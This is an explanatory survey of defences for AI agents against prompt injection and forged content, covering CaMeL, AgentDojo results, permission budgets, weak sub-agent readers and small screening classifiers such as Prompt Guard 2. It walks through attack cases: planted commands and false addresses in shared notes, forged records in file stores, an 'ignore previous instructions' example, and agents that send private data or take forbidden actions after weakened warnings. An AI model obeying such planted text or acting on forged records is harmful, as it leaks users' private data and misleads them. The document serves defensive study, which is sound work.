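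Suppose Joan types, "Send our coach the form he asked for at the last crew meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." Anyone in the club can edit the notes. The privileged model sees her request but not the notes, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("crew meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the coach's address", notes, EmailAddress)
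title   = ask_quarantined("Which form did he ask for?", notes, Text)
form    = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=form)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches a line that calls the quarantined model, it accepts only an answer of the stated type, such as an email address.

The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values keeps their sources, so `address` is tagged as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that checks the call and its tags and allows or refuses it. Here, the policy might allow emails to people in Joan's contacts and ask her about anyone else.

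If nobody has tampered with the notes and the coach is in her contacts, the form goes out without a question. An attacker could try to interfere in several ways:

- **A new command.** A line in the notes tells any AI to email all of Joan's files to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that sends other files.
- **A false address.** The notes give an attacker's address as the coach's new one. It is a valid email address, so Willison's original design would send the form there. CaMeL's policy finds that the address is not in Joan's contacts and asks her.
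- **A false title.** The notes say that the coach asked for Joan's discharge letter. The recipient is genuine, so a policy that checks only the recipient would let the letter go. A policy that also checks the letter's permitted readers would stop it.

The quarantined model doesn't have to detect any of these attacks. It can be weak and easy to fool, because ordinary code controls what its answers can affect. This is a great advantage for a small mediator, which would otherwise have to recognize and resist the planted text itself.

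However, the tags show where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the coach is new and Joan has no address for him, she gets the same question whether the address in the notes is right or wrong, and has to check the address herself.

### A local reader and a remote planner

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller quarantined model, because extracting data is probably easier than planning and writing code. They add that this model could run on the user's own machine. The company running the privileged model would then see the user's request but never the contents of the files. Joan's mediator could read the files while a frontier model plans the task.

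This reveals less than PAAC, where the remote planner receives a masked report after each step. But the request still goes out in full, so a mediator might have to mask it first. Error messages can also reveal private text. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud model writes the program and a small local model interprets the user's data. When a program fails, the cloud model receives the error report, which may contain some of that data. With a capable planner, the system was more accurate than an agent that used the same small model for everything.

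A planner given only the request may lack the information about the user's files that it needs to write a good program. *PlanTwin* (2026) gives the planner a sanitised stand-in for the user's environment and keeps the raw data and execution on the device.

CaMeL treats outside text as hostile but assumes that the planner is trying to carry out the user's request. If the planner were a remote model with other goals, it could write a harmful program, and the policies would block only the tool calls that someone had thought to forbid.

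### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, such as sending a malicious link to a colleague. Pairing tasks with attack goals gives 949 tests, each with the attack hidden in text that tools return.

The table combines results from three papers. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with its own undefended runs. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reruns CaMeL with other models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among several agents and protects each agent with CaMeL, without any policies.

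| Model | Test | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, CaMeL | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Li and colleagues | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-max | Li and colleagues | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
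| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack with every model, but the drop in task completion varied widely. It was 40 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 13 with GPT-5.5. A more capable planner therefore makes CaMeL more useful, while the protection hardly depends on the planner's ability. The implementation also matters. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

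CaMeL is also slower and more expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as an undefended agent on a subset of tasks that Li and colleagues timed.

A score of zero on AgentDojo is not strong evidence by itself. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached zero with a model that removed suspicious text from tool results, while GPT-4o still completed 74.1% of the tasks. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A fixed set of attacks also can't measure CaMeL's main advantage, which is that some attacks can't work however the attacker words them.

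These experiments also provide little evidence about a small local reader, because Li and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues both used the same model to plan and to read. A weak reader still wouldn't have access to any tools, but it might misread the notes and so fail more tasks.

### What the plan stops and what the policy stops

Some attacks fail merely because the privileged model writes the program before any model reads the untrusted text. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. In the other 47, the program already contained a suitable action, such as a payment, so the attacker only had to change a value.

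Policies are meant to stop these harder attacks, but they also block some legitimate work. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policies, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from about 67–71% to 37.5%. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports a similar drop for another system that fixes its plan in advance, where checking the flow of data cut task success on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many ordinary requests, such as "pay the bill in this file", require the agent to act on outside data, which a strict policy forbids.

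One way to recover these tasks is to let the planner make exceptions before it sees any outside data. In Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built, the program can specify that a particular untrusted value may go into a payment. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, though this figure is imprecise because there are only 16 of them. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

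Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data's origin doesn't help here, because the user has told the agent to follow the file's instructions. The only remedy at this level is to forbid such payments.

ToolFence recovers tasks differently. It turns the user's request into narrow permissions, such as one payment to the recipient named in a particular bill. If a task needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add permission for it. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every AgentDojo attack, completed 64.3% of the tasks and took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. But its security again depends partly on a model's judgement. It also failed in some tests where the user's own request gave the attacker's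 account as that of a new landlord.

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result, whereas a CaMeL program can choose only among the branches that the planner has already written.

Li and colleagues give the example of logging in to a website that emails the user a code and explains where to enter it. The agent has to follow those outside instructions to log in. If the planner didn't expect the code, its program has no step for fetching it.

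The planner can defeat the purpose of the separation by writing a program flexible enough to do anything. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any of its tools as the file instructed. Text in the file could then determine the agent's actions, as it could in an agent with no defence.

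### Errors in the enforcing code

CaMeL's guarantee depends on ordinary code being correct, and Garby and colleagues found a mistake in how the interpreter tracks data. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter doesn't tag `rich` as depending on the balance. The program can then email an outsider whenever `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

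CaMeL also retries after a program fails, and its interpreter doesn't track what each failure reveals. One refusal may reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, but repeated attempts can reveal all the data. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out such errors. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that even blocked requests can leak information if an attacker can see their contents.

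Protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. One agent fetched the data and another sent the message. The coordinating agent's request to the sending agent included the summary, which contained a planted instruction. The sending agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers then passed commands and data through separate channels, which lowered the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

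### Permissions that only shrink

ChainCaps lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, and restricts where the data may travel. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a list of permitted destinations, which they call its budget. When a tool *t* combines the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the budget *B* of the result is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

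where Pass(*t*) is the list of destinations that the tool's description allows for its output. The result can go only to places that appear on every list. If Joan's discharge letter may go to her screen or the clinic, and the crew notes may go to her screen, the clinic or the club, a summary of both may go to her screen or the clinic. However many tools rewrite the summary, it can't regain permission to go to the club unless Joan grants an exception.

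In tests with five strong models, ChainCaps reduced the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. Some of the remaining attacks involved writing a script to run later, where ChainCaps could not monitor it.

These results depend on someone describing each tool and data source correctly. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked all attacks and allowed all harmless tasks when experts wrote the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and allowed half of the harmless tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues also say that writing policies is a burden of CaMeL. Joan is unlikely to write good policies herself, so she would depend on whoever supplied the defaults.

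### DelegateGuard and the contents of a permitted message

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinking permissions to agents that hand work to other agents. A grant specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data the holder may use, what the holder may do with that data and where the holder may send it. An agent can pass on all or part of its grant but can't add to it, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that came from it. Ordinary code checks each proposed action.

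The experiment shows that such a check relies little on the model. Given planted instructions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. But when the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to the grants, 30 of 45 attacks got through.

In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. The agent put details of an undisclosed security flaw in the comment, and the program allowed it because the agent had permission to post there.

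Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem affects any check that ignores a message's content and length. If such a check allows a harmless message to a public destination, it must also allow a message containing a secret when the destination, agent, stated purpose and labels are the same, because it cannot distinguish the two. Inspecting the contents can help, but a simple monitor that blocked any message containing the secret also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

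CaMeL's tags are harder to evade because the interpreter sets them, not the agent, but they can't solve this problem either. Suppose Joan wants to announce on the club's public page when she will be back in the boat, and the answer is in her discharge letter. The policy has to allow text based on the letter on that page. The quarantined model writes the text, and if it also reads the crew notes, a line planted in the notes could cause it to mention the warfarin.

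## When a weaker model reads on behalf of a stronger one

CaMeL can use a weak quarantined model because ordinary code limits which actions its answers can trigger. But Joan often wants only information, and a false answer can do harm without triggering any action. If someone edits the crew notes to say that members may row four weeks after a hip replacement, a weak model may report this as fact, and the code will have no suspicious tool call to block.

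*CapLite* (2026), which presents a defence for agents built on small models, includes a case in which an attacker planted an instruction in a travel review. The instruction was only to include a particular sentence in the final answer. Gemma-4-12B repeated the sentence under three defences, including CapLite, because the model that wrote the answer had read the review.

The planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports. Adding as few as 13 words to one frequently retrieved page could make 38% to 51% of the reports on a topic cite the attacker's text. Excluding pages that any user can edit stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

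### A forged record in a file store

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether it matters which agent reads such text. They asked agents questions about 180 fictional facts, whose answers were in files on disk, and planted one or more forged records among the files. They counted an error when an agent adopted the forged answer. A careful reader could notice that the forgery lacked *provenance* (information about where it came from) and contradicted the original record.

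The experiments used unmodified versions of two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simpler reference program. In each, a strong model either searched the files itself or gave that job to a *sub-agent*, a separate model that does a side task and returns a report. The table shows errors out of 180.

| Program and forgery | Strong model reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads | Weaker sub-agent reads |
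|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strongest set of forgeries | 1 | 0 | 75 |
| Codex, forged expert note | 0 | 1 | 44 |

In the reference program, five pairings with a weaker reader produced 553 errors in 900 trials, while three pairings of a model with a copy of itself produced 11 errors in 540 trials.

| Strong model | Reader | Errors out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148 |
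| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

GPT-4o-mini led to almost the same number of errors when it read for two different strong models, which suggests that the reader matters more than the model it reports to. Wang and Mannby's results don't quite fit their claim that errors rise steadily as the reader gets weaker. As a reader, gpt-oss-20b did worse than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, even though OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* puts it level with o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on common benchmarks. General ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how carefully a model reads.

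The experiment also can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because Wang and Mannby deliberately made forgeries that only a careful reader would detect.

They say these products are built to delegate to a cheaper model, but the products no longer do so by default. Claude Code's built-in file-searching agent always ran on Haiku, a small model, until a change that Anthropic (2026) announced mid-year. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now runs on the same model as the main conversation, except in some setups where it runs on Opus when the main model is the more expensive Fable. In Codex, a sub-agent also uses the main model unless the user chooses another, although OpenAI recommends a faster, cheaper model for jobs that mostly involve reading.

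### Why the stronger reader did better

The equally strong sub-agents are the most important control. If delegation alone caused the errors, these readers should have caused many too.

The cause appears to be omissions in the weak reader's reports. When the strong model read the files itself, it detected the missing provenance in all 180 cases. The weak reader's report mentioned it in only 96, so in the other 84 the strong model had to judge the answer without the main warning sign.

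The evidence for this explanation is partly correlational. A strong model that delegates also takes fewer steps and works from different material, and the design can't separate these effects. Wang and Mannby say a proper test, which they have not run, would keep the delegation the same and either force or forbid one check of the original record.

The researchers also had limited control over the products. Only the reference program let them match the instructions given to different readers. In Codex, they could restrict the sub-agents only through instructions, and they checked each trial for compliance. Repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13.0% of the time, which is too little to explain a difference such as 0 against 44 but makes small differences hard to interpret.

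A model may also be more likely to accept a false claim when it comes in a sub-agent's report. In a simulated test, models adopted a false claim in 85% of trials when it came as a sub-agent's report, and in 46% when the same text came as a message from a peer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every peer message but adopted the same content from the report. A remote model might likewise trust a mediator's report more than it should.

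### How summaries lose warnings

A weaker model can miss a warning sign, or notice it and leave it out of its report. Omissions happen even when nobody is attacking. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations for another agent. The conversations contained facts that agent needed and limits on the use of private details, such as "do not include in the final report".

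A judge model scored each limit from 1 (fully preserved) to 0 (absent), with intermediate scores for paraphrased and weakened versions. The average was about 0.80 when summaries could be any length and 0.57 when they were capped at 25 words. Even the short summaries kept almost all the needed facts.

The next agent had to write something for an audience that shouldn't see the private details. When the limit was vague, such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed them in 73% of cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50% and Qwen3-32B in 38%. With an explicit limit, all three revealed them in less than 15% of cases. A separate field listing the permitted audience reduced leaks to 0 of 48 for each of the two models in the main tests. However, the researchers filled in this field from the correct answers. When they entered the wrong audience, leaks rose to 44 of 48, so a mediator would have to work out the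 right audience before the field could help.

A warning can also remain in a summary but lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to send a summary to a supplier. A reviewer correctly finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions this but calls the approval a formality, and the next agent asks to send the summary anyway.

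Sun and colleagues tested 64 handoffs, most of them with weakened warnings, using two setups for the agent that had to act. The agent recognised the warning as a reason to stop in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored the full description of the problem, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

In a related test, a warning that stated only which approval was missing lowered the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%. The rate fell to zero when the warning also had an explicit label saying that the action must stop. Telling the next agent what the warning meant for its decision apparently mattered more than giving it the details.

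This suggests that a mediator should put doubts in a separate field and state what follows from them, such as "no source given: do not rely on this". A weaker model that missed the problem would leave the field empty. Ordinary code could instead copy each file's author and origin into the report, at least where the file records them in a standard form. These details would give the remote model some of the context it needs to decide whether to trust the report. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) warns that handoffs often remove that context.

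### Where the strong model also failed

A strong model can still accept false information when it reads the files itself. In one condition of the file-store experiment, the strong model reading alone adopted the forged answer in 172 of 180 cases. According to the paper's abstract, strong models searching the store themselves made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, so those trials can't include this condition.

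Wang and Mannby also gave 18 models a forged document in a simulated test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol adopted the false answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 8% of cases. When a peer merely asserted something false, the two strong models never accepted it, but the small one did in 51% of cases. Across the 18 models, those that were better at resisting one kind of deception tended to be worse at resisting the other (a rank correlation of −0.76).

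Strong models may simply give more weight to documents than to unsupported claims, which helps only if the documents are genuine. Their advantage in the file store probably came from searching for and comparing records rather than a general ability to recognise forgeries.

Plain planted instructions failed in every version of the file-store experiment, even with a weak reader. But such attacks can still work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. More capable models were not consistently safer there either, as the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano.

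The effect of a weak reader also did not appear with a code repository, so the finding is about looking up facts in a collection that contains forgeries. Other kinds of delegated reading may work better.

### Errors passed along a chain

In another experiment, Wang and Mannby used a chain of three agents. An attacker talked to a worker, which then reported its conclusion to a third model, the *aggregator*. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original record. The researchers tested five aggregators from three companies, with 150 to 180 questions each.

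With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated the false answer in 751 of 757. Stronger aggregators did no better, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 passed on errors that attackers couldn't get them to make directly. The aggregators had only the worker's report to go on, so a more capable model's better judgement couldn't make up for the missing evidence.

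When the aggregators received the original record along with the false report, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker had still fooled the workers.

The defences had less clear-cut results in a test with one of the real products. Delegation without a defence led to 15 errors in 40 trials.

| Defence | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 40 |
| Sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 of 40 |
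| Warning that the store may be unreliable | 1 of 40 |
| Strong model must read the record itself | 0 of 40 |

The difference in results between the quotation and the warning could easily be due to chance, so a simple warning may be enough against these forgeries. However, the table doesn't show how often a suspicious reader would reject a genuine correction.

### If the reader is on the user's device

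The weak models in the file-store experiment were sub-agents chosen because they were cheap. None was a local filter protecting a user's files, and none had been trained to look for forgeries. Among the readers in the reference program, gpt-oss-20b most resembles a mediator, because OpenAI designed it to run on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also led to the most errors, 148 of 180, which is a reason to worry about using an untrained local model in this role.

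If Joan's local model summarises a folder that contains a forged discharge letter, a better remote model won't necessarily detect the forgery. Even with citations like those in Minions, the remote model couldn't look for a second letter that says something different.

The most effective defence is to show the original to the stronger model, but this conflicts with the purpose of a private mediator. Joan can let the remote model read a public web page directly, although this exposes the remote model to any instructions planted there. For her medical file, she would have to reveal at least the relevant passage, perhaps with the personal details masked. She could first try warning the local model that some files may be false, since this reveals nothing to the remote model.

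A result from Wang and Mannby is more encouraging for local models. They had a supposed expert make a false claim, with a citation, to 13 models. Without the original record, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer in all 180 cases. With the record in view, it made no errors, and neither did 11 of the other 12 models. So a mediator that holds the user's files may be quite good at checking a specific claim against a known original, even if it is bad at finding the right record in a folder that someone has tampered with.

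## Small models that screen text and proposed actions

A mediator that summarises a page can leave out the detail that would have warned the stronger model. A mediator that only judges the page, then either passes on the original or blocks it, avoids this problem. The systems below assume that the screening model is trusted, that attackers wrote some of the incoming text, and that the remote model is not malicious but is easy to fool.

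### Prompt Guard 2 and its threshold

In 2025, Meta released Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both small enough to run on any laptop. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time, less than a page of text, and returns a score from 0 to 1. Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, lists a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. For longer documents, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

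The user sets a threshold, and the program blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so the share of attacks caught means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller caught 88.7% when each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger model took 92 milliseconds to process a full window of text, and the smaller took 19.

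Those recall figures are for English *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model drop its own safety rules. Meta tested planted instructions separately, on AgentDojo. With thresholds that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%, compared with 22.2% for the best competitor.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 may therefore let through a physiotherapy page that asks AI readers to forward a discharge letter, because the request doesn't explicitly try to override anything.

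*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other checks. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's request, and stops the agent if it drifts from that request. CodeShield uses fixed rules to find insecure patterns in code the agent writes.

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the work, reports that the success rate of AgentDojo attacks fell from 17.6% to 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 and to 1.7% with LlamaFirewall. In a separate test on Meta's own data, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. If it had also caught 83% of the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed on AgentDojo, only about 0.6% would have succeeded, rather than 1.7%. The two checks may therefore miss some of the same attacks, although the figures come from different tests. AlignmentCheck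 ran on Llama 4 Maverick, which is far too large for a laptop, so Joan could run only LlamaFirewall's other two parts herself.

### Results outside Meta's tests

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 texts from four public collections. It compared Prompt Guard 2 with GPT-5.5 and with Jev, a hosted commercial model that returns probabilities for decisions.

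| Detector | Attacks caught, threshold 0.5 | Harmless texts flagged, threshold 0.5 | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 9.2% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.05 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 0.04 s |
| Jev | 35.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 0.19 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 3.9 s |

At the default threshold, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless texts than of the attacks. The mix of texts partly explains this. About 86% of the attacks came from a single collection of instructions planted in outside content, and many of these probably contain no explicit wording about overriding other instructions. Researchers had also chosen some of the harmless texts because they resemble attacks.

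The capability gap is large here, since GPT-5.5 caught about twelve times as many attacks as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. But no detector caught more than an eighth of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so even a frontier model could not have blocked them reliably without many false alarms.

The scores also did a poor job of showing which texts needed further review. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 1.1% of being attacks. Using sample data to rescale the scores made them less extreme but didn't change their order, so it couldn't help the classifier tell attacks from harmless texts.

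*LongPIBench* (2026) found the opposite failure on long documents. Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks, but it flagged 41% of the harmless documents in a résumé-screening task, 75% in a paper-review task and 95% in an email-summary task. Splitting a document may contribute to such errors, because each segment can trigger a false alarm. If each segment has a 1% chance of doing so and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 50 segments has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

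Other detectors vary just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two classifiers that started from the same base model. One caught 8% of planted instructions with a false positive rate of 4.2%, and the other caught 99.8% with a false positive rate of 82.4%. The paper also tested a language model as the detector, using four wordings of its prompt. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. A mediator's developer can therefore change the threshold accidentally by rewording a prompt.

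*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that several learned detectors, including Prompt Guard, did far worse against attackers who adapted to them than their published figures suggest.

### Guard models for requests and answers

Larger open-weight guard models can also screen the remote model's answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy along with the text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. Joan could write her own policy, such as "flag any answer that tells me to change my medication without asking a doctor", and revise it without retraining the model.

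The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. It fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version, with 117 billion parameters, was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures don't give the recall or false positive rate, or show how well either version would detect planted instructions. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex risks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where speed matters less than good, explained labels, so they are a poor choice for checking every page an agent opens.

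Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), its generative variant reads a request or an answer and labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. It also names the kind of harm and, for answers, says whether the model refused. A user can make the filter stricter or looser by choosing whether to block "controversial" text. The other variant, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels each token as the remote model produces it, so a mediator could stop an answer before it is complete.

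These models rarely mistake harmless text for an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in prompt injection. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. Each group had only 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts.

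A model can have a low false positive rate on this test without being good at detecting planted instructions, because a model that flags nothing gets a perfect score. Qwen3Guard checks for categories such as violence and illegal acts, and a request to forward a discharge letter may not fit any of them. An answer that gives Joan the wrong week to start rowing may not fit any either, and detecting that error takes medical knowledge.

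### One planted page in 10,000

Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 pages, it will flag the real one 95% of the time, along with about 100 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *π* is the share of pages with a planted instruction. Here it is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

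On the public web, planted instructions may be rarer still. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. This count is a minimum because they searched only for known phrases and variations on them. The pages were concentrated on 285 hosts, so most browsing would never reach one. The rate could be much higher in the inbox of someone an attacker has targeted.

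Khodayari and colleagues found these pages in two stages. A fast keyword search reduced the 1.2 billion addresses to 20,350 candidate pages, and a partly manual review confirmed just under half of them. Google scanned the web in a similar way, using pattern matching first, then Gemini, then human reviewers. It found that most matches were harmless, often research papers or security articles about prompt injection.

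A mediator can have a small classifier read every page and a slower model read only the pages that the classifier flags. The table applies this to the example, assuming that both stages have a recall of 95% and that their misses are independent. In the optimistic version, the second stage wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages it receives. The other version assumes 20%, because these are pages that the first stage has already wrongly flagged, such as articles about prompt injection.

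| Screening | Real pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Alarms that are real | Alarms that are real at one page in 124,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| Two stages, second wrong on 1% | 0.90 | 1 | 47% | 6.8% |
| Two stages, second wrong on 20% | 0.90 | 20 | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The second stage adds little time because it reads only about 1% of the pages. At the speeds Lan and colleagues measured for Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-5.5, the average page would take about 0.08 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds if GPT-5.5 read every page. Joan could use a remote model for the second stage when screening public web pages. For her emails, she would need a local model, or would have to reveal the flagged ones to the remote model.

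This arrangement removes false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the first stage missed. To catch those, the mediator has to send on unflagged pages too. Lan and colleagues tried this by sending the texts with the least certain scores to GPT-5.5, which they had set to err heavily towards blocking. To miss fewer than 1% of attacks, they had to send on about 92% of all texts, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. Attacks made up 88% of their texts, so the 92% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary browsing. The same problem probably arises there, though, because a mediator can't pick out missed attacks that the first stage scored as clearly harmless.

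### Chrome's action critic

A mediator can also judge the agent's proposed actions without reading the page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a check, which Google added to the Gemini agent in Chrome. One model, the *planner*, reads web pages and proposes the next action. A second model, the *User Alignment Critic*, decides whether that action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the unfiltered page. If it rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can revise its plan. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

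Suppose Joan asks the agent to find a cheap seat pad for rowing, and an instruction planted in a product review causes the planner to propose opening her email. The critic compares "find a cheap seat pad" with "open email" and rejects the action. Like AirGapAgent's minimiser, the critic never receives the attacker's text, but it runs after planning instead of before.

The isolation also has drawbacks. If the review falsely claims that one seat pad is the cheapest, the planner may put it in the basket. The critic may then approve it, because the action fits Joan's goal and the critic hasn't seen the other prices. An attacker may still have some indirect influence, because the planner chooses the action after reading the page. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic *directly*.

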